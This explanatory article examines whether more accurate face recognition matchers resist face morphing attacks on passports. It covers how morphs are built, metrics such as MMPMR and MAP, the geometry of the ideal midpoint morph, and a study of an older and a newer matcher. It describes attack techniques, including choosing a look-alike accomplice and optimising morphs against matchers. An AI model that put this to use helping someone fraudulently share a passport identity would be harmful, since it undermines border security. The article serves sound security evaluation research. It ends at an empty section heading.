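# Do better face recognition systems resist face morphing attacks?

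## How a morphing attack works and how its success is measured

A face morphing attack lets two people share one identity document. Someone blends photographs of both into a single portrait, called a morph, and one of them gets a passport with that portrait. The morph resembles both people, called its contributors, so a border officer or a face recognition system may accept either as the holder. The University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack* explains that this breaks what the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets passport standards, calls the "unique link" between a travel document and its legitimate holder.

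Face recognition has improved a great deal since researchers first described the attack, but it is harder than it looks to test whether better systems are also better at rejecting morphs. The usual accuracy figures do not cover morphs, because a morph is not a stranger's face, and the share of morphs that get through depends heavily on a setting that the system's operator chooses.

### Two faces, one passport

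*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the idea with a story about a criminal who starts to book a flight, remembers that the police want him, and calls a friend for help. *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* (Ferrara and Franco, 2022) describes the attack in more detail, in what amounts to four steps.

A morphing attack begins with an accomplice who has no criminal record and is willing to apply for a passport. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide for public agencies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that a morph works best when both people can plausibly claim the photo as their own, which usually means they are the same sex and similar in age and race.

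The attackers then blend the two faces into one photograph. They may give the accomplice's face more weight, because the accomplice has to stand in front of an official with the picture, while the other person may only have to get past a machine.

In the third step, the accomplice applies for a passport in his or her own name and hands in the morph. If the official notices nothing, the office issues a genuine passport, which passes all the optical and electronic checks at the border because nobody has forged or altered it. Officials are unlikely to notice a morph unless they know what to look for. *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, a survey by Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, cites an experiment in which people accepted 68% of evenly blended morphs when they knew nothing about morphing, and 21% after a briefing.

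Finally, the second person travels on the passport. At an automated gate, a camera takes a live picture, and software compares it with the image in the passport's chip. That image is partly the second person's face.

The attack depends on the third step, which works only where applicants supply their own photographs, as many do. *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems* (Venkatesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists New Zealand, Estonia and Ireland as countries where people renewing a passport upload a digital image. Elsewhere, applicants bring a paper print, which the office scans. Printing and scanning mostly helps the attacker, although it destroys fine detail. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) printed and rescanned 5,483 morphs and tried them on eight morph detectors, programs that judge whether an image is a morph. The detectors' average equal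 error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of morphs missed equals the share of genuine images flagged, rose from 11% to about 42%. The morphs remained highly effective against all four face recognition models in the study.

Applicants cannot submit a morphed photo if the passport office takes the picture itself. Ferrara and Franco call this live enrolment the most effective remedy, but they think it very unlikely that every country will adopt it. Even if every country did, passports issued earlier would remain a risk. Nobody knows how common morphs are in practice. According to Ngan and Grother, the known cases were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work.

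### How a matcher decides

The part of a face recognition system that compares two images is the matcher. In current systems a neural network turns each face into an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Training arranges these arrows so that two photographs of one person point in similar directions and photographs of different people do not. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

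$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. In *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, Apila (2026) ran a compact matcher called EdgeFace on frontal portraits taken under controlled conditions. Pairs of images of the same person scored 0.876 on average, and pairs of images of different people scored 0.015.

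Some pairs of images of the same person score low because of age, lighting or pose, and some pairs of images of strangers score high. The operator therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the matcher accepts two images as the same person. The threshold determines two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Some papers call these FAR and FRR.

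To set a threshold for an FMR of 0.1%, engineers compare many pairs of different people and find the score that only one pair in a thousand reaches. A stricter threshold rejects more strangers but also more rightful holders. In one of Apila's calibrations, tightening the target FMR from 0.1% to 0.001% raised the threshold from 0.640 to 0.725 and the FNMR on the controlled portraits from 0.33% to 5.94%.

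The threshold in use is called the operating point, and people usually state it as the FMR or FNMR it produces. In 2015 the European border agency Frontex recommended an FMR of 0.1% with an FNMR below 5% for automated gates. The central matching service of the European Union's newer Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers from outside the Union, must keep its FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%.

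An FMR of 0.1% means that the system wrongly matches about one in a thousand pairs of photographs of different people. This rate does not apply to morphs, because a morph contains part of the face of the person at the gate. The survey by Scherhag and colleagues gives an example from a commercial matcher with its threshold at 0.5, which corresponds to an FMR of 0.1%. The two contributors scored 0.03 against each other, which indicates almost no similarity. Other photographs of each of them scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against their morph, well above the threshold.

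Every comparison has a reference, the stored image, and a probe, the image that the matcher compares with it. In the passport attack, the morph is the reference, and live captures of the two contributors are the probes. A morph can also be the probe, as when someone holds a printed morph up to the camera during remote enrolment, or when a passport office searches a new application photo against its database of earlier holders. At the gate, the attackers want high scores for both contributors. In a database search, however, Ngan and Grother expect a morph to bring up earlier photographs of a contributor with "high but reduced" scores, and the reduction may reveal the morph. The standard measures of attack success cover the case where the morph is the reference.

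### Families of morph

Landmark morphs are the oldest kind. Software finds matching points on the two faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, warps both faces to a common shape and averages their colours. The result keeps much of both identities, but it often has ghostly double edges around the irises, nostrils or hair, which a patient attacker can retouch.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce faces that a second network cannot distinguish from real photographs. To make a morph, an attacker mixes the two contributors' faces in the GAN's internal code, and the GAN generates a new face from the mixture. These morphs have fewer blending marks than those made by landmark blending, but *MorDIFF* (2023) notes that GAN methods of its time preserved the contributors' identities much less well.

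Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. *MorDIFF* applied them to morphing, again by mixing the internal codes of two faces. More recent methods include *StableMorph* (2025), which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion, and *Arc2Morph* (2026), which uses Arc2Face, a model that generates faces from identity embeddings.

### Counting the morphs that succeed

A morph that matches only one contributor is useless for sharing a passport. Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues (2017), in *Biometric Systems under Morphing Attacks*, built this into a measure with an unwieldy name, the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR). It is the share of morphs that match both contributors at the threshold in use:

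$$\mathrm{MMPMR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\min\left(S_m^{1},S_m^{2}\right)\ge\tau\right]$$

Here *M* is the number of morphs, τ is the threshold, and the two values *S* are the scores of morph *m* against its two contributors. The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 otherwise. (The 2017 paper has "greater than" in place of "at least", which matters only for a score that falls exactly on the threshold.) Only the lower of the two scores counts, because the attack is as good as its weaker half. Take four morphs and a threshold of 0.40:

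| Morph | Score, contributor 1 | Score, contributor 2 | Lower score | Matches both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | yes |
| B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.33 | no |
| C | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 | yes |
| D | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 | no |

Two of the four morphs succeed, so the MMPMR is 50%. Morph B fails despite having the highest single score in the table, because its second contributor could not use the passport.

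The probes should be photographs that were not used to make the morph, as Scherhag and colleagues insist. A test that compares the morph with its source photographs leaves out the ordinary variation between two photographs of the same person.

At real gates, travellers can try more than once and cameras take several frames. Suppose morph A is compared with two probes of each person. Contributor 1 scores 0.52 and 0.44, and contributor 2 scores 0.47 and 0.38. One version of MMPMR uses each person's best score, so morph A succeeds. Another multiplies the two people's success rates, here 100% and 50%, and counts the morph as half a success. Venkatesh and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the fully mated morph presentation match rate (FMMPMR), which requires every attempt by both contributors to match. Morph A fails on this measure because the 0.38 attempt does not match. When Venkatesh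 and colleagues tested landmark morphs on ArcFace, a widely used open-source matcher, at an FMR of 0.1%, the MMPMR was 95.8% and the FMMPMR was 86.0%.

Both measures concern one matcher at a time, but a traveller may meet gates from several manufacturers. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed a table called the morphing attack potential (MAP). The entry in row *r* and column *c* is the share of morphs that match both contributors in at least *r* attempts each, on at least *c* matchers. The formula counts matchers separately for each contributor, so the two people need not match on the same ones. The requirement gets stricter down the rows and across the columns, and is strictest in the bottom right corner.

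Ferrara and colleagues filled in such a table for 5,748 morphs, with ten gate images of each contributor and four open-source matchers, each set to an FMR of 0.1%. Three of its ten rows give the pattern:

| Attempts that match, at least | 1 matcher | 2 matchers | 3 matchers | 4 matchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

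In the same data, blends that favoured the accomplice reached the top left cell less often. Of the blends with a 30% share for one contributor, 25.8% reached it, compared with 53.5% of even blends.

In August 2025, ISO and IEC adopted MAP in ISO/IEC 20059:2025, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025). The standard also defines summary curves and a weighted average of the table, and includes the caution that an evaluation of resistance "is not a security evaluation". *StableMorph* and *Arc2Morph* both report their results as MAP. As Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge, the table's columns count matchers without identifying them. MAP therefore measures how dangerous a set of morphs is but not how vulnerable any particular matcher is, which limits its use in determining whether better matchers resist morphs.

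The low numbers in their table also need careful interpretation because three of the four matchers performed poorly on genuine comparisons. At the chosen thresholds, Facenet, Dlib and VGG-Face wrongly rejected between 27% and 32% of them, compared with 6% for ArcFace. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that a matcher that rejects so many rightful holders makes the attack look weaker than it is.

The 2017 paper that introduced MMPMR already had a correction for this, the relative morph match rate (RMMR). It compares the success of morphs with the success of honest travellers:

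$$\mathrm{RMMR}=1+\mathrm{MMPMR}-(1-\mathrm{FNMR})=\mathrm{MMPMR}+\mathrm{FNMR}$$

An RMMR of 100% means that the matcher accepts morphs as often as it accepts genuine pairs. With an MMPMR of 41% and an FNMR of 1%, the RMMR is 42%. Because RMMR is the sum of these two rates, either one can raise it. In one of the paper's illustrations, the threshold is so strict that no morph succeeds and 55% of genuine comparisons fail. The RMMR there is 55%, higher than in the case where 41% of morphs succeeded. Reporting MMPMR and FNMR side by side is more informative.

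### The attack window and the operating point

Pairs of photos of different people mostly get low similarity scores, pairs of the same person mostly get high ones, and morphs tend to score in between. A usable threshold has to lie above almost all the scores for different people and below almost all the scores for the same person. A matcher's attack window is the room it leaves for morphs at its operating point, and MMPMR measures it.

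The window moves with the threshold. If the operator in the four-morph example raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.45, only morph A still succeeds and the MMPMR drops to 25%. At 0.50 it is zero. If the operator instead lowers the threshold to 0.35, the MMPMR is 75%, and at 0.30 all four morphs succeed. The matcher and the morphs are the same throughout, so an MMPMR of 50% reported without its threshold is almost useless for judging how well the matcher resists morphing.

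Stating the FMR helps, but less than one might hope, because the threshold that goes with a given FMR depends on whose faces the engineers used to set it. Apila set thresholds for EdgeFace on two collections of computer-generated faces, FLUXSynID and Syn-Multi-PIE, and on the two combined, and then tried 2,175 landmark morphs of 102 people. Apila reports how often a morph matched the less similar of its two contributors, which for two people is the same thing as MMPMR. The thresholds are in brackets:

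| Target FMR | Set on FLUXSynID | Set on both | Set on Syn-Multi-PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73.4% (0.492) | 41.6% (0.567) | 13.6% (0.640) |
| 0.05% | 63.4% (0.518) | 29.9% (0.597) | 7.6% (0.663) |
| 0.01% | 40.8% (0.570) | 8.8% (0.656) | 1.8% (0.708) |

Down each column, the window narrows as the target gets stricter, as expected. Across the top row, the MMPMR ranges from 14% to 73%, even though the matcher, the set of morphs and the nominal FMR stay the same. On controlled portraits of real people, the threshold of 0.492 produced an FMR of about 0.0007%, more than a hundred times lower than the nominal 0.1%. A threshold that actually gave 0.1% on such portraits would be even lower and would accept more morphs.

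The strict threshold of 0.640 also shows why FNMR should be reported alongside MMPMR. It wrongly rejected only 0.33% of genuine pairs among the controlled portraits, but 28% in a collection of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, which would be unworkable at a border gate.

How much a stricter setting helps also depends on the type of morph. Paulo and colleagues report that lowering ArcFace's FMR from 1% to 0.1% cut the MMPMR from 93.0% to 70.8% for MIPGAN-II, a type of GAN morph, but only from 99.3% to 95.6% for landmark morphs made with the OpenCV software.

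That 95.6% and the figures for EdgeFace do not show that the small matcher resists morphs better than ArcFace. All are nominally at an FMR of 0.1% and come from morphs of faces in the same London portrait collection, but the two studies used different morphing tools and set their thresholds on different faces. Apila's table shows that the choice of faces alone can change the result by 60 percentage points. A fair comparison of two matchers needs the same morphs and probes, thresholds set on the same pairs of strangers, and the FNMR of each.

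## Why a more accurate matcher can accept more morphs

A matcher becomes more accurate by giving higher scores to photographs of the same person, lower scores to photographs of different people, or both. Either change can also lead it to accept more morphs, even though neither involves morphs directly. In *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Morphing*, a summary of doctoral research at the University of Twente, Kelly states as a rule that the better a matcher distinguishes ordinary faces, the more vulnerable it is to morphing. Simple geometry explains why this can happen and when it need not.

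### The ideal morph

Let *a* and *b* be the embeddings of the two photographs that the attackers blend, each an arrow of length 1, and let *c* = *a·b* be the similarity score between them. The attackers want an image whose embedding lies as close as possible to both. As Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019), in *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, point out, the best choice is the midpoint between the two arrows. To find it, one adds the arrows and rescales the sum to length 1. The squared length of the sum is *a·a* + 2*a·b* + *b·b* = 2 + 2*c*, so the ideal morph has the embedding

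$$m=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2+2c}}$$

At the gate, the camera takes a probe with embedding *p*, and the matcher gives it the score

$$p\cdot m=\frac{p\cdot a+p\cdot b}{\sqrt{2+2c}}$$

Suppose the probe shows the first contributor. Then *p·a* is the genuine score, which this person would get with an unmorphed passport photo, and *p·b* compares two different people. If the contributors are unrelated, a good matcher makes both *c* and *p·b* roughly zero, so the morph's score is about *p·a* divided by √2, or 71% of the genuine score.

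The unrelated contributors' arrows are 90 degrees apart, and the ideal morph is 45 degrees from each. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71, so a traveller's score against the morph is 0.71 times their genuine score, rather than half of it. A traveller whose genuine score is 0.6 scores 0.42, and one whose genuine score is 0.8 scores 0.57. Both pass an illustrative threshold of 0.36.

### Higher genuine scores and lower thresholds

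The same arithmetic shows how better recognition of the real person helps attackers. When the genuine score rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the morph's score rose by 0.14. A matcher that has learned to ignore a new haircut or poor lighting also ignores them when it compares a face with a morph.

Andrews and colleagues measured this effect by varying the photographs instead of the matcher. For three open-source matchers, they calculated the ideal midpoint for random pairs of people and compared it with other photographs of both. They kept the threshold the same throughout, set for an FMR of 0.1% on varied photographs from the web. About 40% of the ideal morphs matched both contributors on such photographs, compared with about 95% on frontal portraits from the Color FERET collection, where two pictures of one person differ much less. The portraits produced higher genuine scores, and a matcher that works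 better on difficult photographs would raise genuine scores in the same way.

Greater accuracy can also lower the threshold. At a fixed FMR, the threshold depends only on the scores of different people. Suppose that these scores follow a bell curve around zero. One in a thousand then lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average, so a standard deviation of 0.117 puts the threshold for an FMR of 0.1% at 0.36. If a newer matcher separates people more cleanly and the standard deviation drops to 0.08, the threshold drops to 0.25. The FMR is still 0.1%, and fewer rightful holders fail. But the morph's score depends on the genuine score, so it does not drop along with the scores of different people. With invented but plausible figures, the two effects add up as follows:

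| | Older matcher | Newer matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Typical genuine score | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Threshold at an FMR of 0.1% | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Score of the ideal morph | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Morph's margin above the threshold | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Genuine score a contributor needs for the morph to pass | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The last row matters most at a real gate, where some live captures are poor. If a poor capture gives a contributor a genuine score of 0.40, the older matcher would reject the contributor against the morph and the newer one would accept them.

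The threshold can fall only so far in this way. If faces were scattered evenly in an embedding of *d* dimensions, the standard deviation of the scores between different people would be about 1/√*d*. This would be 0.088 for 128 dimensions and 0.044 for 512, which would put the thresholds at about 0.27 and 0.14. Andrews and colleagues found that their three matchers came fairly close to an even scatter.

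### When the window closes

There is a ceiling on how well any morph can do. Take any image at all, with embedding *x*. The lower of its two scores cannot exceed their average, *x*·(*a* + *b*)/2, and that average is largest when *x* points in the direction of *a* + *b*. Therefore

$$\min(x\cdot a,\;x\cdot b)\;\le\;\frac{\lVert a+b\rVert}{2}=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

The ceiling is 0.71 for unrelated faces and 0.81 for a pair who score 0.3 against each other. *Worst-Case Morphs* (Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis, 2021) uses the equivalent formula cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. The same argument applies to the two live captures at the gate, with *c* as the score between them. A threshold above the ceiling blocks every morph of that pair, whatever software the attackers use.

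But rightful holders have to clear the threshold too. If typical genuine scores are around 0.6, a threshold above 0.71 would reject most travellers. Even on Apila's controlled portraits, where genuine scores were high, a threshold of 0.725, just above the ceiling for unrelated faces, rejected about 6% of genuine pairs.

An operator may not need a threshold that high, because the ceiling assumes a live capture that the matcher scores as identical to the source photograph, which hardly ever happens. If genuine scores were all close to 0.8, a threshold of 0.65 would accept the rightful holders and reject ideal morphs of unrelated people, which would score about 0.57. Genuine scores have to be consistent as well as high, because the lowest score the operator wants to accept must be more than 71% of the highest.

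So greater accuracy could also help the defender. The gap between the genuine score and the ideal morph's score widens from 0.18 to 0.23 as the genuine score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. But the operator benefits only by raising the threshold into that gap. If the operator fixes the FMR instead, the threshold can fall as scores for pairs of different people cluster more tightly.

Andrews and colleagues studied how training affects this problem. They expected newer training methods, which push the faces of different people further apart, to allow stricter thresholds and so perhaps stop more morphs. But these methods also place two random people's embeddings at right angles more reliably, which leaves the ideal morph at 45 degrees from each. They thought the remedy was to pull photographs of the same person closer together, though doing this too much makes a matcher worse with people it has not seen.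 They suggested training matchers to separate genuine pairs from ideal morphs, not just from pairs of different people, an idea close to later work on morph-resistant matchers.

Attackers can counter this by choosing an accomplice who looks like them, which raises *c* and therefore the ceiling. In experiments by Andrews and colleagues, landmark morphs of random pairs succeeded about 66% of the time against the LtNet256 matcher, compared with about 77% when the accomplice came from the half of the population most similar to the attacker.

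### Turning the midpoint into a picture

A passport application requires a photograph, so Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis tried to create a "worst-case morph", a photograph whose embedding is the midpoint. They used MobileFaceNet, a small open-source matcher with 128-dimensional embeddings, and trained a decoder network to turn embeddings back into faces. The decoder received the midpoint of two people's embeddings, along with a code for the background, expression and other details of one person's photograph. They trained it to produce pictures that looked like that one person but had MobileFaceNet embeddings near the midpoint. To a human, the result looks like the accomplice alone, which would make it hard for an official to challenge. Finally, they refined each picture separately with 200 small adjustments to the decoder's input.

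They tested the method on 506 pairs of photographs of similar-looking people, with every matcher set to an FMR just below 0.1%. These are the MMPMRs:

| Matcher | Landmark morphs | Refined worst-case pictures | Midpoint embedding itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet, used to make the pictures | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace, not used | 85.4% | 61.1% | 100% |
| VGG16, not used | 63.0% | 43.1% | 100% |

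The pictures almost reached the theoretical bound on MobileFaceNet, where their scores were hard to tell apart from genuine ones. They were less effective than ordinary landmark morphs on the two other matchers. Each matcher has a midpoint that would fool it every time, but a picture at one matcher's midpoint may be far from another's.

Attacks succeed less often on matchers they weren't built for, but the size of the drop varies a good deal. Andrews and colleagues had trained a similar decoder on a matcher called SENet128. At an FMR of 0.1%, its pictures succeeded 77% of the time on SENet128, 71% on a close relative and 54% on LtNet256, which has a different design and different training data. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) reports higher success rates with decoders for ArcFace and ElasticFace. At the same FMR,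 counting each person's best probe, their pictures succeeded 88% to 98% of the time on the matcher they were built for and 75% to 92% on the other. ArcFace and ElasticFace use related training methods, so the drop might be greater on a vendor's private system.

These very successful pictures are small and blurry outside the face, and Colbois and colleagues acknowledge that a passport official might easily notice these flaws. They also used the image generator StyleGAN to make a realistic version, which succeeded 29% to 52% of the time on the known matcher and 16% to 42% on the other. An attacker who has to fool both a person and a machine cannot yet count on this method to come close to the bound.

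### Predicting vulnerability without making morphs

Nobody needs a morph to calculate a midpoint, so it should be possible to estimate a matcher's vulnerability from ordinary photographs. In 2017, Gomez-Barrero, Rathgeb and colleagues, in *Is Your Biometric System Robust to Morphing Attacks?*, proposed a way to do it from scores alone. They assumed that a morph's score would lie halfway between the average genuine score μ and the score *s* of the two contributors against each other. With a threshold τ, the attack succeeds if

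$$\frac{s+\mu}{2}>\tau,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad s>2\tau-\mu$$

The predicted success rate is the share of pairs of different people whose score exceeds 2τ − μ. With the illustrative threshold τ = 0.36 and an average genuine score μ = 0.6, the two contributors must score more than 0.12 against each other. If the scores of different people have a standard deviation of 0.117, about 15% of random pairs qualify. If the average genuine score rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, about 75% qualify.

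Gomez-Barrero and colleagues applied the method to one face, one iris and one fingerprint system, all at an FMR of 0.1%. The iris system was the most accurate, with an FNMR of 0.58%, but its predicted vulnerability was almost 100%. The fingerprint system had an FNMR of 7.8% and a predicted vulnerability of 2.8%. The face system, an older design that predates deep learning, was the least accurate, with an FNMR of 19.8% and a predicted vulnerability of 44.6%. The researchers concluded that accuracy and robustness have no direct relationship. Tightening the threshold to an FMR of 0.01% reduced the iris system's predicted vulnerability to below 1% but raised its FNMR to 5.33%.

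All of those figures are predictions. The following year, *Predicting the Vulnerability of Biometric Systems to Attacks based on Morphed Biometric Information* (Gomez-Barrero, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2018) compared a refined version of the prediction method, which uses the contributors' own genuine scores, with real attacks. It worked quite well for iris templates, predicting 2.68% against a measured rate of 1.95%. For 8,853 landmark face morphs on the open-source matcher OpenFace, at an FMR of 0.1%, it predicted 0.27%, but the measured rate was 9.58%. Part of that gap arises because the 9.58% counts each person's best attempt. Over all combinations of attempts, the rate was 2.45%, still nine times the prediction.

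Gomez-Barrero and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the matcher's compression of a whole face into 128 numbers, which moves the morph closer to both contributors. Another possible reason is that averaging two scores amounts to comparing the probe with (*a* + *b*)/2, an arrow that is too short because it hasn't been rescaled to length 1. For unrelated faces and a genuine score of 0.6, the average is 0.30, below the illustrative threshold, while the midpoint formula gives 0.42, above it. It is unclear how much of the error this explains, because the OpenFace set-up used a trained classifier for its scores instead of a plain cosine.

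*Worst-Case Morphs using Wasserstein ALI and Improved MIPGAN* (Kelly, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) avoids the averaging by calculating the midpoints directly. It does this for eight open-source matchers, again at an FMR just below 0.1%, and also tests landmark morphs. Its protocol differs from that of the 2021 study, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined.

| Matcher | FNMR | MMPMR, midpoint embeddings | MMPMR, landmark morphs |
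|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 0.0% | 98.8% | 56.9% |
| CurricularFace | 0.0% | 99.0% | 45.9% |
| ArcFace | 0.2% | 97.9% | 70.7% |
| MobileFaceNet | 0.5% | 97.5% | 65.7% |
| FaceNet (Inception) | 3.4% | 71.8% | 36.8% |
| PocketNet | 3.8% | 84.2% | 34.1% |
| Dlib | 5.8% | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| VGG16 | 7.6% | 92.0% | 36.4% |

Kelly and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to morphing, and the results broadly support them. The four matchers with an FNMR of 0.5% or less would accept nearly every ideal morph, while the other four would accept between 72% and 92%. The pattern does not hold within the less accurate group, where VGG16 has both the highest FNMR and the highest theoretical vulnerability.

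### Where the geometry fails

The main weakness of the geometric argument, as the landmark column shows, is that it assumes a picture exactly at the midpoint. Of the eight matchers, ElasticFace and CurricularFace have the lowest FNMRs and the highest theoretical vulnerability, yet they accepted fewer landmark morphs than ArcFace and MobileFaceNet did. Averaging the pixels of two faces does not average their embeddings, and how far a blended picture misses the midpoint varies between matchers. Similarly, the three matchers tested by Andrews and colleagues had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but at an FMR of 0.1% they accepted between 37% and 66% of landmark morphs.

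A matcher that rejects existing morphs for this reason may still accept new ones. When Kelly and colleagues optimised pictures using MobileFaceNet alone, ElasticFace accepted only 14% of them and CurricularFace 9%. When they added ElasticFace to the optimisation, ElasticFace accepted 82%, and CurricularFace, which was not used in either optimisation, accepted 47%. Pictures could therefore get close to the midpoint on both matchers, but most of the earlier ones had not.

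The formulas also assume that the matcher compares single embeddings by their cosine, which a commercial product may not do. They treat the difference between a person's passport photo and live capture as unrelated to the other contributor. But if both live captures have the same harsh lighting, for example, *p·b* may not be near zero even for people who look nothing alike.

The size of the threshold effect also has to be measured, because newer training may narrow the spread of scores for pairs of different people a lot or hardly at all.

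## A controlled test of an older and a newer matcher

In December 2020, Marriott, Romdhani and colleagues at IDEMIA, a French company that sells face recognition systems, and the engineering school Ecole Centrale de Lyon measured the threshold effect on two working matchers. In *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks*, they attacked a matcher designed in 2017 and another designed in 2019 with the same morphs. Their experiment is still the most direct test of whether a better matcher leaves a smaller attack window, but both matchers are long out of date, so the percentages are not figures for today's airport gates.

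When both matchers were set to the same false match rate (FMR), the newer one accepted more morphs of one kind and fewer of another. When they were set to the same false non-match rate (FNMR), the newer one rejected almost all the morphs.

### Two matchers and two kinds of morph

Marriott and colleagues chose the best photograph of each of 5,478 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of press photographs of well-known people. To find each person an accomplice, they drew fifty others at random and took the one a matching algorithm scored as most similar, much as a criminal might look for a double among friends and acquaintances. They then morphed each pair using two methods, producing one morph with each.

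Both methods rely on StyleGAN, a GAN whose internal code has a separate part for each layer of the network. The parts for early layers control large features such as pose, and those for later layers control details such as wrinkles. Adjusting these parts independently lets a slow search find a code that reproduces a real photograph quite precisely.

The midpoint method runs this search for each of the two photographs, averages the two codes and generates a face from the average. Venkatesh and colleagues had tested a similar method earlier that year.

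The average of two codes need not give a face halfway between two identities, because StyleGAN's code does not keep identity apart from everything else. Marriott and colleagues therefore developed the dual biometric method, which searches directly for a face *x* that a matcher finds close to both photographs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Apart from a term that keeps the face realistic, the search minimises

$$\lVert B(x)-B(x_1)\rVert^2+\lVert B(x)-B(x_2)\rVert^2$$

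where *B*(*x*) is the embedding of *x*. This sum is smallest halfway between the two embeddings, so the method aims at the ideal morph. The matcher inside the search was SENet, an open-source network. It was neither of the two matchers under test, so the attack used no knowledge of the systems that it had to fool.

Many biometric morphs failed because they matched one person much better than the other, while midpoint morphs more often failed because they matched both people weakly. The biometric morphs also looked cleaner, because the search never reproduces the original pictures, whereas midpoint morphs keep the flaws of the press photographs. But when Marriott and colleagues tried the biometric method on passport-style portraits, the result looked like a casual snapshot, and they thought a passport office would probably refuse it. They avoided this by making the search preserve the background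 of the original portrait.

The older matcher followed a design called DeepVisage, and the newer one followed ArcFace.

### At the same false match rate

Marriott and colleagues first set both matchers to an FMR of 0.001%, or one pair of strangers in 100,000:

| At an FMR of 0.001% | Older matcher | Newer matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pairs rejected (FNMR) | 0.73% | 0.25% |
| Midpoint morphs accepted (MMPMR) | 1.99% | 2.96% |
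| Biometric morphs accepted (MMPMR) | 3.88% | 2.34% |

The newer matcher rejected a third as many genuine pairs as the older one, but it accepted about 50% more midpoint morphs. Both matchers accepted morphs roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times as often as they accepted strangers.

Marriott and colleagues plotted the scores and found that the newer matcher separated midpoint morphs from genuine pairs better than the older one did. But it separated strangers from genuine pairs better still, so its threshold, set at the score that only one pair of strangers in 100,000 reached, was lower. The lower threshold let in more midpoint morphs than the better separation kept out, which is the threshold effect that the geometry predicts.

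The share of biometric morphs that succeeded fell from 3.88% to 2.34%, possibly because the older matcher had more in common with SENet than the newer one did. Optimised pictures tend to work better on matchers similar to the one they were built for. If so, an attacker who ran the search on a matcher similar to ArcFace might have obtained the opposite result. The drop is therefore weak evidence that accuracy itself protects against this kind of morph.

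### At the same false non-match rate

An operator who replaces an old matcher with a better one does not have to keep the FMR fixed. The operator can instead go on rejecting as many honest travellers as before and use the improvement to raise the threshold. Marriott and colleagues tried this by tightening the newer matcher until it also rejected 0.73% of genuine pairs:

| At an FNMR of 0.73% | Older matcher | Newer matcher |
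|---|---|---|
| Pairs of strangers accepted (FMR) | 0.001% | 0.000181% |
| Midpoint morphs accepted (MMPMR) | 1.99% | 0.07% |
| Biometric morphs accepted (MMPMR) | 3.88% | 0.00% |

Out of 10,000 midpoint morphs, the older matcher would accept 199. The newer one would accept 296 when set to the same FMR, but only 7 when set to the same FNMR. Out of 100,000 honest travellers, the newer matcher would turn away 250 at the same-FMR setting and 730 at the stricter same-FNMR setting.

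So the same experiment shows that the newer matcher is worse against midpoint morphs at a fixed FMR and much better at a fixed FNMR. At a fixed FMR, most of the improvement appears as fewer failures for honest travellers, while at a fixed FNMR all of it appears as better security.

An operator can also set the newer matcher's threshold so that it both accepts fewer midpoint morphs and turns away fewer travellers than the older matcher. A rough interpolation between the newer matcher's two settings, on a logarithmic scale, suggests that it would accept 1.99% of midpoint morphs, the same as the older matcher, at an FNMR of about 0.3%. At any FNMR between that and 0.73%, it would do better on both measures. On these data the newer matcher is better, and it accepts more midpoint morphs than the older one only if the operator lowers the threshold until the FNMR falls below about 0.3%.

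The stricter of the two thresholds lowered the FMR by a factor of 5.5 and the share of midpoint morphs that succeeded by a factor of about 42. Marriott and colleagues write that a small increase in FNMR can make the success rate of attacks "plummet".

Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. It turns away 480 more honest travellers in every 100,000 and blocks 289 more midpoint morphs in every 10,000. If one traveller in 100,000 carried such a morph, the gate would turn away about 16,600 extra honest travellers for each additional morph it stopped. If one in 1,000 did, it would turn away about 166. Most of these travellers would lose only a few minutes at a desk, but the airport would have to staff it.

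### Weaknesses of the experiment

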